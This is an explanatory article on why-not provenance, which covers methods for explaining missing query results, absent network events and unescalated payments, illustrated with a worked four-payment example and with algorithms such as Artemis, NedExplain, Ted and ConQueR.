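# Why-not provenance: explaining what a distributed automated system failed to do

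## Records of how results arise, and questions about results that did not

Provenance is the record of which inputs and rules produced a result. Database researchers borrowed the word from the art world, where it means the history of who owned a work. *Data Provenance* (Glavic, 2021) says it emerged as a topic in database research in the late 1990s. People who study computer networks and scientific workflows also use it, often to find faults. When a figure in a report looks wrong, someone can trace its provenance back to the entry or formula that produced it. Why-not provenance extends this kind of record to results that never appeared, such as a row missing from a query's answer, a packet that did not arrive, or a warning that nobody sent.

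Explaining why something did not happen is harder than explaining why something did, because an event gives the investigator a place to start. When a program stops, for example, a programmer can read the backtrace, the list of steps that led to that point. *Diagnosing Missing Events in Distributed Systems with Negative Provenance* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2014) describes a network administrator who finds that a server is receiving requests meant for another server. She can trace one of those requests to the last switch that forwarded it, find the faulty instruction there, trace that instruction to the control program that issued it, and continue from effect to cause until nothing remains to explain. If a server instead stops receiving requests of some kind, she has no request to trace and may not know where the missing ones would have come from.

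Network faults often first show up as something that failed to happen. Wu and colleagues read two months of posts, starting in November 2013, on three mailing lists where network people discuss faults, and sorted the first symptom each poster described into "something bad happened" and "something good failed to happen". The second kind made up 15 of 29 diagnostic posts on one list, 14 of 19 on another and 38 of 46 on the third, where a high share is unsurprising because the list covers outages. Threads about absences tended to be longer, and more of them ended without a firm cause. The sample is small, and the people who sorted it were about to propose a tool for the problem, but even on the list with the lowest share, about half the diagnostic posts raised questions that a backtrace cannot answer.

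The same question arises about networks of AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next action, such as calling a tool or messaging another agent. For example, a payment goes out that somebody should have stopped, and no agent raises an alarm. Whether methods built for databases and computer networks can explain the missing alarm depends on what those methods need. A case small enough to check by hand shows this best, but it requires a few definitions first.

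### Facts, rules and derivations

A tuple is one row of a table, or one fact, such as "payment p1 goes to Acme". Base tuples come directly from outside the system, and the system works out derived tuples by applying rules. A rule states that a fact follows whenever certain other facts hold. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a machine should hold the tuple A(P) whenever it holds a tuple B(Q) and Q is twice P. If the machine holds B(10), the rule yields A(5), and the explanation for A(5) is that B(10) exists and 10 is twice 5. Applying a rule to particular facts in this way is called a derivation. A database query is also a set of rules, and the rows of its answer are derived tuples, so the same vocabulary can serve for databases, networks and a company's written procedures.

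Glavic's introductory example is a table of three students and a table of three teachers, each with the number of cups of coffee the person drinks in a day. A query asks for the names of everybody who drinks more than one cup. As rules, it says that a name belongs in the answer if a student of that name drinks more than one cup, and also if a teacher of that name does. The answer is Aishe, Peter and Astrid. There happen to be two Peters, a student on three cups and a teacher on two, and the query drops duplicates, so a single row stands for both men. The provenance graph of that row looks like this, with each line resting on the lines indented beneath it:

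```
Peter is in the answer
    derivation by the student rule
        student Peter drinks 3 cups a day
    derivation by the teacher rule
        teacher Peter drinks 2 cups a day
```

The two derivations are alternatives. If we delete the student, the name stays in the answer because the teacher still supports it. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) uses the word "witness" for a set of input tuples that is enough to guarantee a result, so this row has two witnesses of one tuple each. Other results need several tuples together. In one of the paper's examples, a query finds travel agencies that run boat tours, with their phone numbers, and each row of the answer needs one tuple for the agency and one for a boat tour. The agency BayTours runs two boat tours, so it has two witnesses, both of which include the agency's own tuple. Lineage, an older form of record, would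 list all three tuples without showing that either tour would have been enough without the other. A useful record has to distinguish tuples that are needed together from tuples that are alternatives, and this distinction matters even more when the result is absent.

In a working system the graph goes deeper, because the facts at the bottom of one derivation are often the results of earlier ones. Wu and colleagues draw the graph for a packet that reaches a DNS server (a machine that looks up internet names) five seconds into a run. The packet arrived because a switch forwarded it. The switch forwarded it because it had a cable to the server and, since second two, an instruction to send such packets down that cable. The network's controller had issued the instruction in response to an earlier packet, following its configuration. The explanation ends with that earlier packet, which came from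 outside, and the configuration setting. *Data Provenance at Internet Scale*, by Chen, Wu and colleagues, describes the same general procedure of linking each effect to its direct causes, and those to theirs, until only basic inputs are left.

### Four payments that nobody escalated

Take a company whose payment system escalates certain payments, which means that it passes them to a person for review. It has one rule for doing so:

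```
escalate(P)  if  payment P goes to vendor V for amount A
             and V is registered
             and A is over 10,000
             and V is not muted
```

Muting a vendor tells the system to raise no escalations about it. Acme, Birch and Dane are registered vendors, and Birch and Dane are muted. Four payments come in.

| Payment | Vendor | Amount | Vendor registered? | Over 10,000? | Vendor not muted? |
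|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | Acme | 9,200 | yes | **no** | yes |
| p2 | Birch | 14,500 | yes | yes | **no** |
| p3 | Cole | 30,000 | **no** | yes | yes |
| p4 | Dane | 4,000 | yes | **no** | **no** |

The system escalates nothing. Payment p1 fails the amount condition, p2 the muting condition, p3 the registration condition, and p4 both the amount and muting conditions. No program crashes and no error message appears, so the reviewer who opens the list of escalations on Friday sees the same empty list as in a week with nothing to report.

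Positive provenance, the ordinary kind, explains results that exist, so it cannot explain this list, for which the rule derived no tuple. The table above contains all the information needed for an explanation, but someone had to think of putting the payments down one side and the rule's conditions across the top, and the two vendor columns depend on an assumption that is not in the data.

### Treating what is not recorded as false

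The company has a list of registered vendors, and Cole is not on it, but no record states that Cole is unregistered. Concluding that Cole is unregistered requires the closed-world assumption, which treats the failure to prove a statement from the records and rules as grounds for taking it to be false. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, contrasts this with the open-world assumption of ordinary logic, under which the answers to a query are only those that can be proved from the data, and an unproven statement stays unknown.

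In the payments example, the assumption makes one condition fail for Cole, who is missing from the register, and another hold for Acme, which is missing from the mute list. An incomplete register would therefore block escalations that should go through, while an incomplete mute list would let through some that someone meant to stop.

How safe this assumption is depends on the list. According to a University of Texas at Austin lecture page, if a company's staff database lists nobody over 80, the company probably employs nobody over 80. The assumption is safer still for registration, since being registered just means being on the register. It is much less safe for a statement like "nobody raised a concern about p3", because people also raise concerns over the phone or in the corridor, and an empty log shows only that no concern was logged.

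A second assumption usually accompanies the first. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, calls it domain closure: the individuals that occur in the database are all the individuals there are. For the payments, it means that p1 to p4 are the only candidates for escalation. A fifth payment that left the company by a route that writes no entry would not show up as unescalated, because the rule covers only recorded payments. Methods for explaining absences need some limit of this sort, because otherwise the number of things that failed to happen is endless. Lee, Ludäscher and Glavic (2018), in *PUG*, limit the candidates to values that occur in the data or the query. When they explain why no traveller can get from Seattle to New York with exactly one change of train, they consider only the four cities in their table as places to change.

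### What a why-not question has to contain

A why-not question is a request to explain why a stated result or event is absent. *High-Level Why-Not Explanations using Ontologies* (ten Cate, Civili and colleagues, 2015) formally defines it as five items, (S, I, q, Ans, a). S is the schema (the tables and the constraints on them), I is the data, q is the query, Ans is the set of answers q returns on I, and a is a tuple not in Ans. In the payments example, S is three tables (payments, registered vendors and muted vendors), I is the nine facts in them, q is the escalation rule, Ans is empty, and a might be p2.

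These five items serve three purposes. The tuple a represents what was expected, the data and the answers record what happened, and the schema and the query describe what could have happened. If any of the three is missing, the question has no answer or a misleading one.

**The expectation** has to come from a person. The formal definition requires only that *a* be absent, so p4 qualifies as well as p2, although hardly anyone would mind that a payment of 4,000 to a known vendor went through without review. Payment p3 is the largest of the four and goes to an unregistered vendor. Many reviewers would call the missing registration the best reason to look at it, but the rule excludes p3 for that very reason. An explanation can show that p3 failed the registration condition, but whether the condition is the wrong way round depends on what the company wanted, which the data don't record. Wu and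 colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system. When a program has a fault, the system will explain in detail how the program as written led to the absence, but only the operator can tell that the program was meant to do something else.

An expectation must also specify a time period. Because an absence lasts over a stretch of time rather than occurring at one moment, Wu and colleagues attach an interval to every absence in their graphs. The statement "Nobody escalated p2" is incomplete without a deadline. A late result counts as missing until it arrives, and Chen and colleagues concede that their provenance cannot explain delays, because it records dependencies but not how long each step took.

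The record has to show what the data were at the time. Suppose somebody takes Birch off the mute list on Thursday, and the reviewer asks about p2 on Friday. The current data contain a payment that meets every condition and an empty list of escalations, so the reviewer could wrongly conclude that the software is broken. Chen and colleagues met this problem with network routes, which may have been replaced by the time anyone hears of a fault. They recorded when facts appeared and disappeared so that an operator could ask about the past.

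Keeping every log entry forever takes storage, but deleting old entries is dangerous under the closed-world assumption, because a fact that has been deleted from the log looks the same as one that was never true. The system that Wu and colleagues built can delete its oldest entries when space runs short, and it can then mark any explanation that reaches back past the cut-off as possibly incomplete. Explanations are also limited to what was logged. Their system could trace a fault to a particular setting, but not to the person who changed it unless that was logged too. Similarly, the facts about p2 show that Birch was muted, but not who did it or why, which is probably what the reviewer most wants to know.

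**The description of what could have happened** has no counterpart in ordinary fault-finding. An investigator explains an event by examining the chain of causes that did occur, but to explain an absence she has to cover every chain that could have produced the event and show where each one broke. The "both" and "either" of the coffee drinkers and the boat tours therefore swap roles. A result exists if any one derivation succeeds, so it is absent only if all of them fail, and a derivation fails if any one of its conditions does. This is why every row in the table of payments needs a "no", and one per row is enough. If the finance staff could also escalate a payment by hand, an explanation that covered only the rule would not show why nobody did so.

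Wu and colleagues consider replacing the description with a comparison of the system before and after the trouble began, but reject this as a general method. Too many things change in a real system at any given moment, most of them unrelated to the fault, and when a chain of events led to the absence, the comparison shows only the last event. For the payments, the comparison cannot be made at all, since nobody can name a time when the system was escalating p2.

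### Missing, wrong and lost

An empty or faulty list can come about in different ways, and they call for different investigations.

Ordinary provenance works well for explaining a wrong result, meaning one that should not be present or that has the wrong content. In Glavic's example, a user who knows that Aishe drinks no coffee is surprised to see her in the answer. Her row depends on one input tuple, so the user checks that tuple, finds the mistaken number of cups, and can ignore the other five tuples. If the company's system had escalated p1, the reviewer could likewise have traced the escalation back to the facts it was based on.

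A missing result is one that no derivation produced, and all four payments are of this kind. Sometimes one fault causes both a wrong result and a missing one. In the network that Chen and colleagues use as an illustration, requests meant for a web server end up at a DNS server. The DNS server's operator sees an intrusion of unexpected packets, each with a path to trace, while the web server's operator sees nothing. An investigator of the missing requests who happens to look at the DNS server can therefore trace the packets that arrived there, which is easier than explaining why none reached the web server. According to Wu and colleagues, people investigating by hand search the network in this way until they find some positive symptom. This works in a small network, but it relies on the missing thing having gone somewhere, so it doesn't help with an escalation that the rule never derived.

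The system may also have produced a result and then lost it. For example, it could have escalated p2 on Monday, only for the message to the reviewer to be lost on the way or for a clean-up job to remove the entry on Tuesday. On Friday the reviewer would see the same empty list as before, but neither the escalation rule nor the muting of Birch would be the cause. The investigator could then start from a positive event, the sending of the message or the removal of the entry, provided that the record goes back to Monday. Wu and colleagues' graphs have one kind of entry for a message that no machine ever sent and another for a message that a machine sent but that did not arrive in the period in question. To explain an absent tuple, their procedure first searches the log for an earlier removal of it. If it finds one, it explains both why the tuple disappeared and why nothing brought it back afterwards.

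## Missing answers in databases: blaming the data, the query or the wording

*Explaining Missing Answers to SPJUA Queries* (Herschel and Hernández, 2010) describes what programmers do when a database query does not return a row they expected. They first reread the query, in case a filter is too strict or a step that combines two tables drops rows with no match. If the query looks right, they search the tables for the rows that should have produced the answer. Database researchers have automated both steps, and have also built programs that write a new query to return the missing row.

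Diestelkämper, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *To not miss the forest for the trees*, sort the results of this work into three categories. A data-based explanation (the literature mostly writes "instance-based") attributes the missing answer to missing input data. A query-based explanation identifies the steps of the query where the expected result was lost. A refinement-based explanation is a rewritten query that returns the result. For payment p3, the 30,000 that went to the unregistered vendor Cole, a data-based explanation is that Cole is not on the register, a query-based one is that the registration check dropped p3, and a refinement-based one is the escalation rule with that check removed. All three describe the same failed derivation, but a reviewer acting on the first would correct the list of vendors, while a reviewer acting on either of the others would correct a rule.

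### Which rows would have to be there

Huang, Chen, Doan and Naughton published an early data-based method in 2008, and Herschel and Hernández took it as their starting point. The idea is to run the rule backwards. The values of the missing tuple go into the rule, and what remains is a list of conditions on the inputs. For p3 the list looks like this, where V and A stand for a vendor and an amount still to be found:

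```
escalate(p3)  needs   a payment row    (p3, V, A)
                      a register row   (V)
                      A over 10,000
                      no mute row      (V)
```

Each row in the list can be one that the tables already hold or a new one that somebody would have to add. Trying the combinations gives these ways to obtain an escalation of p3:

- Use the existing payment row, which makes V Cole and A 30,000, and add Cole to the register.
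- Add another payment row for p3, to Acme, for any amount over 10,000.
- Add another payment row for p3, to some vendor who is neither registered nor muted, for any amount over 10,000, and register that vendor.

A second payment row to Birch or Dane would not help, since both are muted. Only the explanation with Cole is useful to the reviewer. The others assume that p3 also went to somebody else, which she knows is false because she trusts the company's payment records. Neither the rule nor the data excludes these explanations, so she has to exclude them herself by marking the payments table as trusted, which means that no explanation may alter it. Huang and colleagues let users mark whole tables or single columns this way. Herschel and Hernández let them mark any part of the data that a query can select, as well as parts of the query results.

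If the reviewer trusts the payments table, p3 has one data-based explanation, the missing registration of Cole. Payment p1 has none, because its row fixes V as Acme and A as 9,200, which makes the condition "A over 10,000" false whatever rows are added to other tables. If the reviewer allows the amount column to change, p1 does have an explanation, which is that its amount would have to be over 10,000. That would be useful only if a clerk had typed 9,200 instead of 92,000. Whether p1 has a data-based explanation therefore depends on which data the reviewer chose to trust beforehand.

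Payment p2 shows a different limit. Birch is registered and the amount is 14,500, so Birch's entry on the mute list is blocking the escalation. The method of Herschel and Hernández cannot identify that entry as the cause, because it explains missing tuples only by adding rows. The queries it covers have no "not" and use the operations abbreviated as SPJUA in the paper's title: selection (keeping some rows), projection (keeping some columns), join (combining tables), union (merging results) and aggregation (computing totals and the like). The company could get around this by keeping a list of vendors who are not muted. The method could then explain p2 by Birch's absence from that list, although the database would hold the same information in a different form.

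Herschel and Hernández built their method into Artemis, a system that helps programmers debug queries. A user enters the missing tuple as a pattern of known values and placeholders, and can add conditions that restrict the placeholders. For example, a user can search for an employee called John whose surname they have forgotten but who they know is under 25. To see how Artemis works, suppose that the finance staff can also escalate a payment by hand, by filing a request. Two rules could then yield the escalation of p3.

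1. For each rule, Artemis writes down a template of the input rows that would be enough to produce the missing tuple. Here one template holds a payment row and a register row, and the other holds a request naming p3.
2. For each template, it copies the existing tables and gives every row a condition. Existing rows get the condition "true". The rows of the template go in beside them as hypothetical rows, with conditions such as "A over 10,000".
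3. It runs the query on these tables. Every row of the result now carries the condition under which it would exist. Some of these rows were in the real result already, some match the missing tuple, and the rest are possible side effects.
4. For each way of producing every missing tuple exactly once, it joins the conditions into one, and adds any limits that the user has set on side effects. A constraint solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of conditions, then accepts or rejects the combination.
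5. It pools the explanations from all the templates and prunes the redundant ones.

The templates keep the list finite because Artemis accepts an explanation only if its rows match a template's rows one for one. Without them, "register Cole, and also register a vendor whom nobody has ever paid" would count as another explanation for p3, as would endless similar additions. The constraint solver addresses a fault that Herschel and Hernández found in the earlier algorithm, which could return explanations that broke the database's own rules, such as the uniqueness of values in a column. If payment numbers must be unique, nobody can add a second row for p3, so the unwanted explanations disappear even when the reviewer forgets to mark the payments as trusted.

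Herschel and Hernández illustrate side effects with the database of an invented photo-sharing site. One view lists who is friends with whom, and another lists the pictures that should interest each user. A programmer wonders why Peter does not appear among John's friends. One explanation is a missing row in the table of friendships, but adding it in one of its two possible forms would also put one of John's pictures on Peter's list. The programmer can tell Artemis to avoid such side effects or keep them to a minimum.

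This matters because the lists get long quickly. In the same example, a programmer asks why John sees no interesting pictures and adds that the picture should come from a friend of his, which makes two missing tuples. Artemis finds 7 explanations for one and 67 for the other, so 469 for the pair. Keeping side effects to a minimum reduces these to 4 and 13, or 52 for the pair. The algorithm of Huang and colleagues handles one missing tuple at a time, and Herschel and Hernández calculate that a simple extension of it would have produced 25 times 396, or 9,900. They report that Artemis runs fast enough for developers to use while they work, but even 52 explanations is a lot to read for a toy database.

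### Which step lost the row

Chapman and Jagadish (2009), in *Why not?*, took the data as given and looked for the step of the query that discarded the missing item. Their method applies to any workflow, meaning any chain of steps that each take in data and pass data on, including a query. It starts with the compatible rows, the input rows that contain the values named in the question and contributed to nothing in the actual result. The program follows these rows from step to step until it finds a step whose input contains compatible rows, or rows derived from them, and whose output contains none. This step is called "picky", and it is the explanation.

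For the payments, suppose the system checks registration, then the amount, then the mute list. Payment p2 passes the registration check because Birch is on the register, passes the amount check with 14,500, and is dropped at the mute check, which is therefore the picky step. But the rule only requires all its conditions to hold, in any order, and database software routinely reorders the checks to save time. With the checks reversed, the answers are as follows.

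| Payment | Picky step if the order is registration, amount, muting | Picky step if the order is muting, amount, registration |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | amount | amount |
| p2 | muting | muting |
| p3 | registration | registration |
| p4 | amount | muting |

Payment p4, the 4,000 that went to the muted vendor Dane, fails both the amount check and the mute check, but only whichever comes first is reported as the cause. Knowing only the first failure is not enough to fix the problem. A reviewer who learns that the amount check dropped p4 might lower the limit to 3,000 and run the system again. Payment p4 would then pass the amount check but fail the mute check, and the only visible change would be an escalation of p1. If the mute check came first, she might take Dane off the mute list, and p4 would then fail the amount check.

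Chapman and Jagadish also reported a user study in which people found such answers useful. That is plausible for payments like p1, p2 and p3, where the named step is the whole reason. The reviewer would probably have found the answer for p4 just as useful when she read it, and would have discovered only after the repair that it was incomplete.

Nicole Bidoit, Melanie Herschel and Katerina Tzompanaki set out to correct the method with an algorithm called NedExplain, published in 2014. Tzompanaki, in *Semi-automatic SQL Debugging and Fixing to solve the Missing-Answers Problem* (2014), shows how it works on a small example. One table gives the populations of China (1,000), France (66) and Greece (11), all in millions. Another gives the cities of Athens (in Greece, 4), Paris (in France, 12) and Hangzhou (9), whose country somebody left blank. A query combines them in these steps, each working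 on the output of the lines indented beneath it:

```
match cities to countries
    leave out China
        keep countries with more than 10 million people
            table of countries
    keep cities with fewer than 8 million people
        table of cities
```

The result is a single row, Athens with Greece's population. A developer asks why it has no row for Hangzhou with a country population of at least 1,000 million. NedExplain starts with the compatible rows in the tables, those for China and Hangzhou, and follows them up through the query. The row for China passes the population filter, but the step that excludes China removes it. The filter that keeps only small cities removes Hangzhou, which has 9 million people. Neither row reaches the matching step, so the search ends.

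Chapman and Jagadish chose to return a single step. NedExplain returns every step that dropped a compatible row, together with that row, so the developer sees that Hangzhou missed the limit of 8 million by one million. Tzompanaki reports that NedExplain ran faster and, on several benchmark queries, found picky steps that the older algorithm did not detect. She helped design NedExplain and wrote the versions of both programs she compared, though Chapman and Jagadish supplied some of their source code.

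NedExplain's answer still depends on the order of the query's steps. If the query matches cities to countries before it filters anything, NedExplain returns only the matching step, because Hangzhou has no country and matches nothing. Once the developer filled in the missing country, the two filters would remove Hangzhou, which is the same problem as with p4.

Bidoit, Herschel and Tzompanaki designed another algorithm, Ted, to remove the dependence on order. Ted does not trace rows through steps at all. It puts the compatible rows together, here China with Hangzhou, and tests every condition of the query on the combination. Three conditions fail: the country must not be China, the city must have fewer than 8 million people, and the city's country must match. Ted writes the answer as a product of the three, meaning that all of them have to change together. If the table held a second row for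 Hangzhou with China filled in, the combination of that row with China would fail only two conditions, and Ted would add a second product for it:

```
(not China) × (under 8) × (same country)   +   (not China) × (under 8)
```

The plus sign separates alternatives, and a number in front of a product would show how many combinations of rows fail in that same way. If each of the three checks is treated as one condition on the payment, the same reasoning gives amount × muting for p4, whichever check runs first. The explanation for why the whole list of escalations is empty would be amount + muting + registration + amount × muting, with one term for each of the four payments.

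Ted is complete in this sense, but it takes a lot of computation because it may have to consider every combination of rows from the query's tables. If the largest table has N rows and the query draws on k tables, the number of combinations can reach N to the power k. A company with a million payments and ten thousand registered vendors has ten billion pairs. Tzompanaki calls the amount of computation prohibitive for large databases, and adds that it is worst when the question is vaguest, as when a user, like the reviewer with her empty list, asks why a result is empty. Tzompanaki suggests remedies that include proposing narrower questions to the user, working on a sample of the data, and spreading the work over many machines.

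Pairing rows without checking whether they are related can also produce explanations that nobody would find by thinking about the subject. Ted, unlike NedExplain, accepts questions that compare values from different tables, so a developer can ask why the result contains no country with fewer people than the city listed with it. The only pair of rows that fits is Greece, with 11 million people, and Paris, with 12 million. Ted correctly explains that this pair is missing because Paris has too many people for the city filter and is not in Greece.

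### Naming sets of steps when data sit inside other data

Many large systems store lists within rows. A person's row may contain a list of addresses, each with a city and a year. Diestelkämper and colleagues use such a table to show how following compatible rows can miss the real mistake. In their example, each person has two lists of addresses, and a query is meant to return the cities where at least one person has worked since 2019, with the names of those people. The query unpacks the second list into separate rows, keeps the years from 2019 on, and groups the names by city. It returns only Los Angeles, with Sue's name, but an analyst expected to see New York.

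Sue's second list contains New York with the year 2018. A method based on tracing follows that entry to the year filter and stops there. But the analyst may have been wrong about which list holds work addresses. If they are in the first list, the mistake is in the unpacking step, which dropped nothing and so can never count as picky. The year filter would also have to change, because no New York entry in the first list is recent enough, so a correct explanation has to name both steps.

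Diestelkämper and colleagues therefore define explanations by how the query could be repaired. A repair can change the settings of the query's steps, such as the constant in a filter or the column that a step unpacks, but it cannot add or remove steps. It succeeds if the query then returns the missing answer. They keep the successful repairs that no other successful repair beats. One repair beats another if it alters only steps that the other also alters, disturbs the original result no more than the other does, and either alters fewer steps or disturbs the result less. The steps altered by each remaining repair form an explanation.

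Two sets of altered steps remain in the example. Moving the year filter back to 2018 alters one step, but it adds San Francisco, with Peter's name, as well as New York. Unpacking the first list and loosening the year filter alters two steps, but besides New York it adds only Peter's name under Los Angeles. Because the first repair changes less of the query but more of the result, the analyst gets both and has to choose, presumably by finding out which list holds the work addresses. Moving the filter back to 2010 would also add New York, but it alters the same step as the 2018 version and could only add more rows, so it isn't a separate explanation.

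For p4, this definition gives the amount check and the mute check as one set, because changing either alone is not enough. It also makes clear that the possible explanations depend on a list of permitted changes, a choice that the older methods hid. The list is a judgement about which mistakes people commonly make. Diestelkämper and colleagues permit a join to become an outer join, which keeps rows with no match, so the registration check can be the explanation for p3. Their list has no change for a step that subtracts one table from another, so such a step can never be blamed. If a programmer had written the muting condition as a subtraction (all payments minus those to muted vendors), the explanation for p2 would have to name the earlier step that picks out the payments to muted vendors.

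Computing these sets exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case. Diestelkämper and colleagues built a faster, approximate version for Apache Spark, a widely used system for processing large datasets. It still follows compatible rows, but it considers several readings of the table at once, for instance with either list of addresses, and it checks after each step whether a row is still compatible. Sue's whole row counts as compatible at the start because New York occurs somewhere inside it. After the unpacking, only one of the two resulting rows mentions New York, but older methods would have kept following both. In their tests the program handled datasets several orders of magnitude larger than earlier work had used, and it often found explanations that existing methods could not. It can also miss some explanations, because only the exact definition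 guarantees that no necessary step is left out.

### A query that would have returned it

A programmer who knows which step removed the missing rows still has to work out how to change it. Tzompanaki points out that a join dropping rows might need a different condition, or might need to become an outer join or even a union, and that each option has its own consequences. In 2010 Quoc Trung Tran and Chee-Yong Chan published ConQueR, a method that generates a repaired query. As Tzompanaki describes it, ConQueR looks for a query that returns the missing rows along with the original result, is similar to the original query, and adds as few other rows as possible.

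For p1 the rewrite is easy. The payment is for 9,200, so a limit of 9,000 admits it:

```
escalate(P)  if  payment P goes to vendor V for amount A
             and V is registered
             and A is over 9,000
             and V is not muted
```

The rewrite changes one number, and the result contains only p1. Payments p2 and p4 still fail the muting condition and p3 still fails registration, so a limit of 5,000, or of zero, would give the same result. Counting extra rows cannot separate these rewrites. Similarity to the original favours the highest limit that works, 9,199, which no company would choose as a policy. The measure of side effects covers only the payments in the table, so it leaves out the hundreds of payments of 6,000 that may arrive next month.

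To escalate p4, the limit has to be below 4,000 and the muting condition has to be removed. These changes also cause unwanted escalations of p1, which is now over the limit, and p2, whose vendor was registered but muted. A search that was stricter about extra rows could avoid both by adding an upper limit, so that the rule escalates payments between 3,900 and 5,000 and ignores the mute list. That rule returns only p4, but it would let every larger payment through without review. The requirement that a rewrite stay similar to the original is meant to exclude such rules, which fit the missing row closely but make no sense.

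Diestelkämper and colleagues distinguish why-not explanation from older work on relaxing queries that return nothing. That work aims to obtain more rows, whichever they are. Lowering the limit slightly would add p1 to the reviewer's empty list of escalations, but if she is worried about payment p3, it would still be missing. ConQueR would avoid this mistake because it starts from a named tuple.

Diestelkämper and colleagues chose not to return rewritten queries, even though their definition relies on them. If people had many lists of addresses instead of two, there would be about as many rewrites, and a developer would have to read and compare them all before choosing one. For p1 there are thousands of possible limits, and the query-based explanation, "the amount check", covers them all. But the reviewer can't tell from "the amount check and the mute check" that repairing both would also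 escalate p1 and p2. To learn that, she needs to see a particular rewrite and its result.

### What each kind takes for granted

Data-based methods assume that the query is right. This is sensible when the tables may be wrong, for instance because a program filled them by extracting facts from text, the kind of data Huang and colleagues designed their method for. The assumption is questionable for p3, since the company may want to hear about unregistered vendors in particular. Adding Cole to the register would produce the missing escalation, but the rule would still miss the next unregistered vendor, and no data-based explanation can identify the rule as the problem.

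Query-based methods assume that the data are right. Tzompanaki states this assumption explicitly and justifies it by arguing that data-based explanations are so numerous, and take so much computation, that they overwhelm the user. Query-based methods therefore cannot identify the blank country beside Hangzhou as the explanation, although filling it in is clearly part of the repair. The developer learns only that the matching step dropped the row. The methods also need at least one compatible row to trace. If the clerk had never entered p3, the program would have no row to trace and so no step to blame, and the whole explanation would be that the payment is missing from the table.

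The rewriting methods assume that the user's expectation is right. Every why-not question starts from an expectation, but ConQueR turns it directly into a new rule, while the other methods leave the rule unchanged until a person decides to change it. If a reviewer who has forgotten that Dane is a trusted supplier asks why nobody escalated p4, she gets a rule that ignores the mute list and also escalates p1 and p2, when the sensible reply would have been that p4 did not need review. A few methods allow for such a reply. Tzompanaki mentions one from 2013, by Islam, Zhou and Liu, for a specialised type of query, which proposes changes to the missing item as well as to the query.

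Explaining some missing answers requires relaxing more than one of these assumptions. A fifth payment, of 6,000 to Cole, would be an example. If the rule is fixed and the payments are trusted, its absence has no data-based explanation, because 6,000 is below the limit whatever the register contains. If the data is fixed, the explanation is the registration check and the amount check together, which suggests dropping the registration requirement. For cases like this, Herschel proposed hybrid explanations in 2013, which name the rows to add and the steps that would still drop the result after they were added. Here, the hybrid explanation would be that Cole is missing from the register and that the amount check would still exclude the payment if Cole were added. A reviewer who knows that the register is always a few weeks behind could act on this without weakening the registration requirement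 for anyone else.

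## Listing every failed derivation, and keeping the list readable

The methods described so far report part of what went wrong, such as a row to add or a step that dropped the result. Other researchers set out to produce a complete record, which has to list every failed derivation, whereas one successful derivation is enough to explain a result that exists. The list of failures is often far too long to read, so shortening it is a separate problem.

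### A query as an argument between two players

*First-Order Provenance Games* (Köhler, Ludäscher and Zinn, 2013) treats the evaluation of a query as a game in which two players, a claimant and a challenger, argue about whether a fact belongs in the answer. They move in turn, and a player with no move left loses. The claimant opens by naming a rule and a value for each of its variables that she says make the fact hold. The challenger picks one of the rule's conditions and says that it fails. She insists that it holds, he denies it, and she must then support it with another rule or a row in the tables.

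Payment p3 sent 30,000 to the unregistered vendor Cole. If the claimant names Cole and 30,000, the challenger picks the condition that Cole is registered, and she loses because she has no row to point to. If she names Acme and 30,000 instead, the conditions on registration, amount and muting are satisfied, but the challenger picks the condition that p3 went to Acme for 30,000, and she loses again. He has a winning reply to anything she names, so the escalation of p3 is a lost position for her.

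A program can find the lost positions by working backwards from the dead ends:

1. A position with no moves is lost for the player who has to move.
2. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
3. A position is lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.

It repeats the last two steps until no labels change. Some games can loop and end in a draw. This can't happen with a query whose rules never refer back to themselves, so every fact is either won or lost.

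The explanation is the part of the game that remains after the program removes all bad moves, meaning those that give the opponent a better outcome than necessary. A player in a won position keeps only her winning moves. A player in a lost position keeps all her moves, since they all lose. The claimant for p3 is in a lost position, so the explanation includes every derivation she could have named. The challenger is in a won position whichever derivation the claimant names, so the explanation includes only the conditions that fail in each one. For a fact that holds, the explanation contains only the successful derivations, each with all its conditions.

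Payment p2 shows what happens when a rule contains a "not". The claimant names the real payment, 14,500 to Birch, and the challenger objects to the condition that Birch is not muted. The challenger must now prove that Birch is muted, so he points to Birch's row on the mute list and wins. The explanation of why the system did not escalate p2 therefore contains an explanation of why Birch is muted. If the mute list came from its own rule, under which a vendor is muted when a manager has asked for it and no audit of the vendor is open, the explanation would continue with the manager's request and the absence of an open audit. Each "not" turns a why question into a why-not question or the reverse, so one method can handle both.

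Köhler and colleagues show that without negation, every line of a why-not explanation ends in a missing input fact. With negation, a line can also end in a fact that is present, such as Birch's entry on the mute list, which Herschel and Hernández's method could not identify.

### Counting the candidates

To list every derivation of p3's escalation, a program must try values for the vendor and the amount. The tables contain four vendors and four amounts, which gives 16 candidate pairs. The table below shows the conditions that fail for each pair, where "row" means that the payments table has no row with that vendor and amount for p3.

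| Vendor tried | 30,000 | 14,500 | 9,200 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acme | row | row | row, amount | row, amount |
| Birch | row, muting | row, muting | row, amount, muting | row, amount, muting |
| Cole | **registration** | row, registration | row, registration, amount | row, registration, amount |
| Dane | row, muting | row, muting | row, amount, muting | row, amount, muting |

Only one candidate, in bold, uses the real payment. Each of the other 15 fails at least partly because p3 did not go to the listed vendor for the listed amount. They are valid candidates because a second row for p3 would be one way to obtain an escalation. Lee and colleagues note that the data-based methods' solutions can be extracted from such a record. Here, the bold entry gives "register Cole", and the two entries that contain only "row" give "add another payment row for p3, to Acme".

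On Friday the reviewer would probably ask why the system escalated nothing at all, and that question leaves the payment unspecified too. It has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 candidates, of which four use real payment rows, the ones in the table that first introduced the payments. With 1,000 payments, each with its own vendor and amount, there are a billion candidates, of which a thousand use real rows. Reading all billion at one per second, without stopping, would take more than 30 years.

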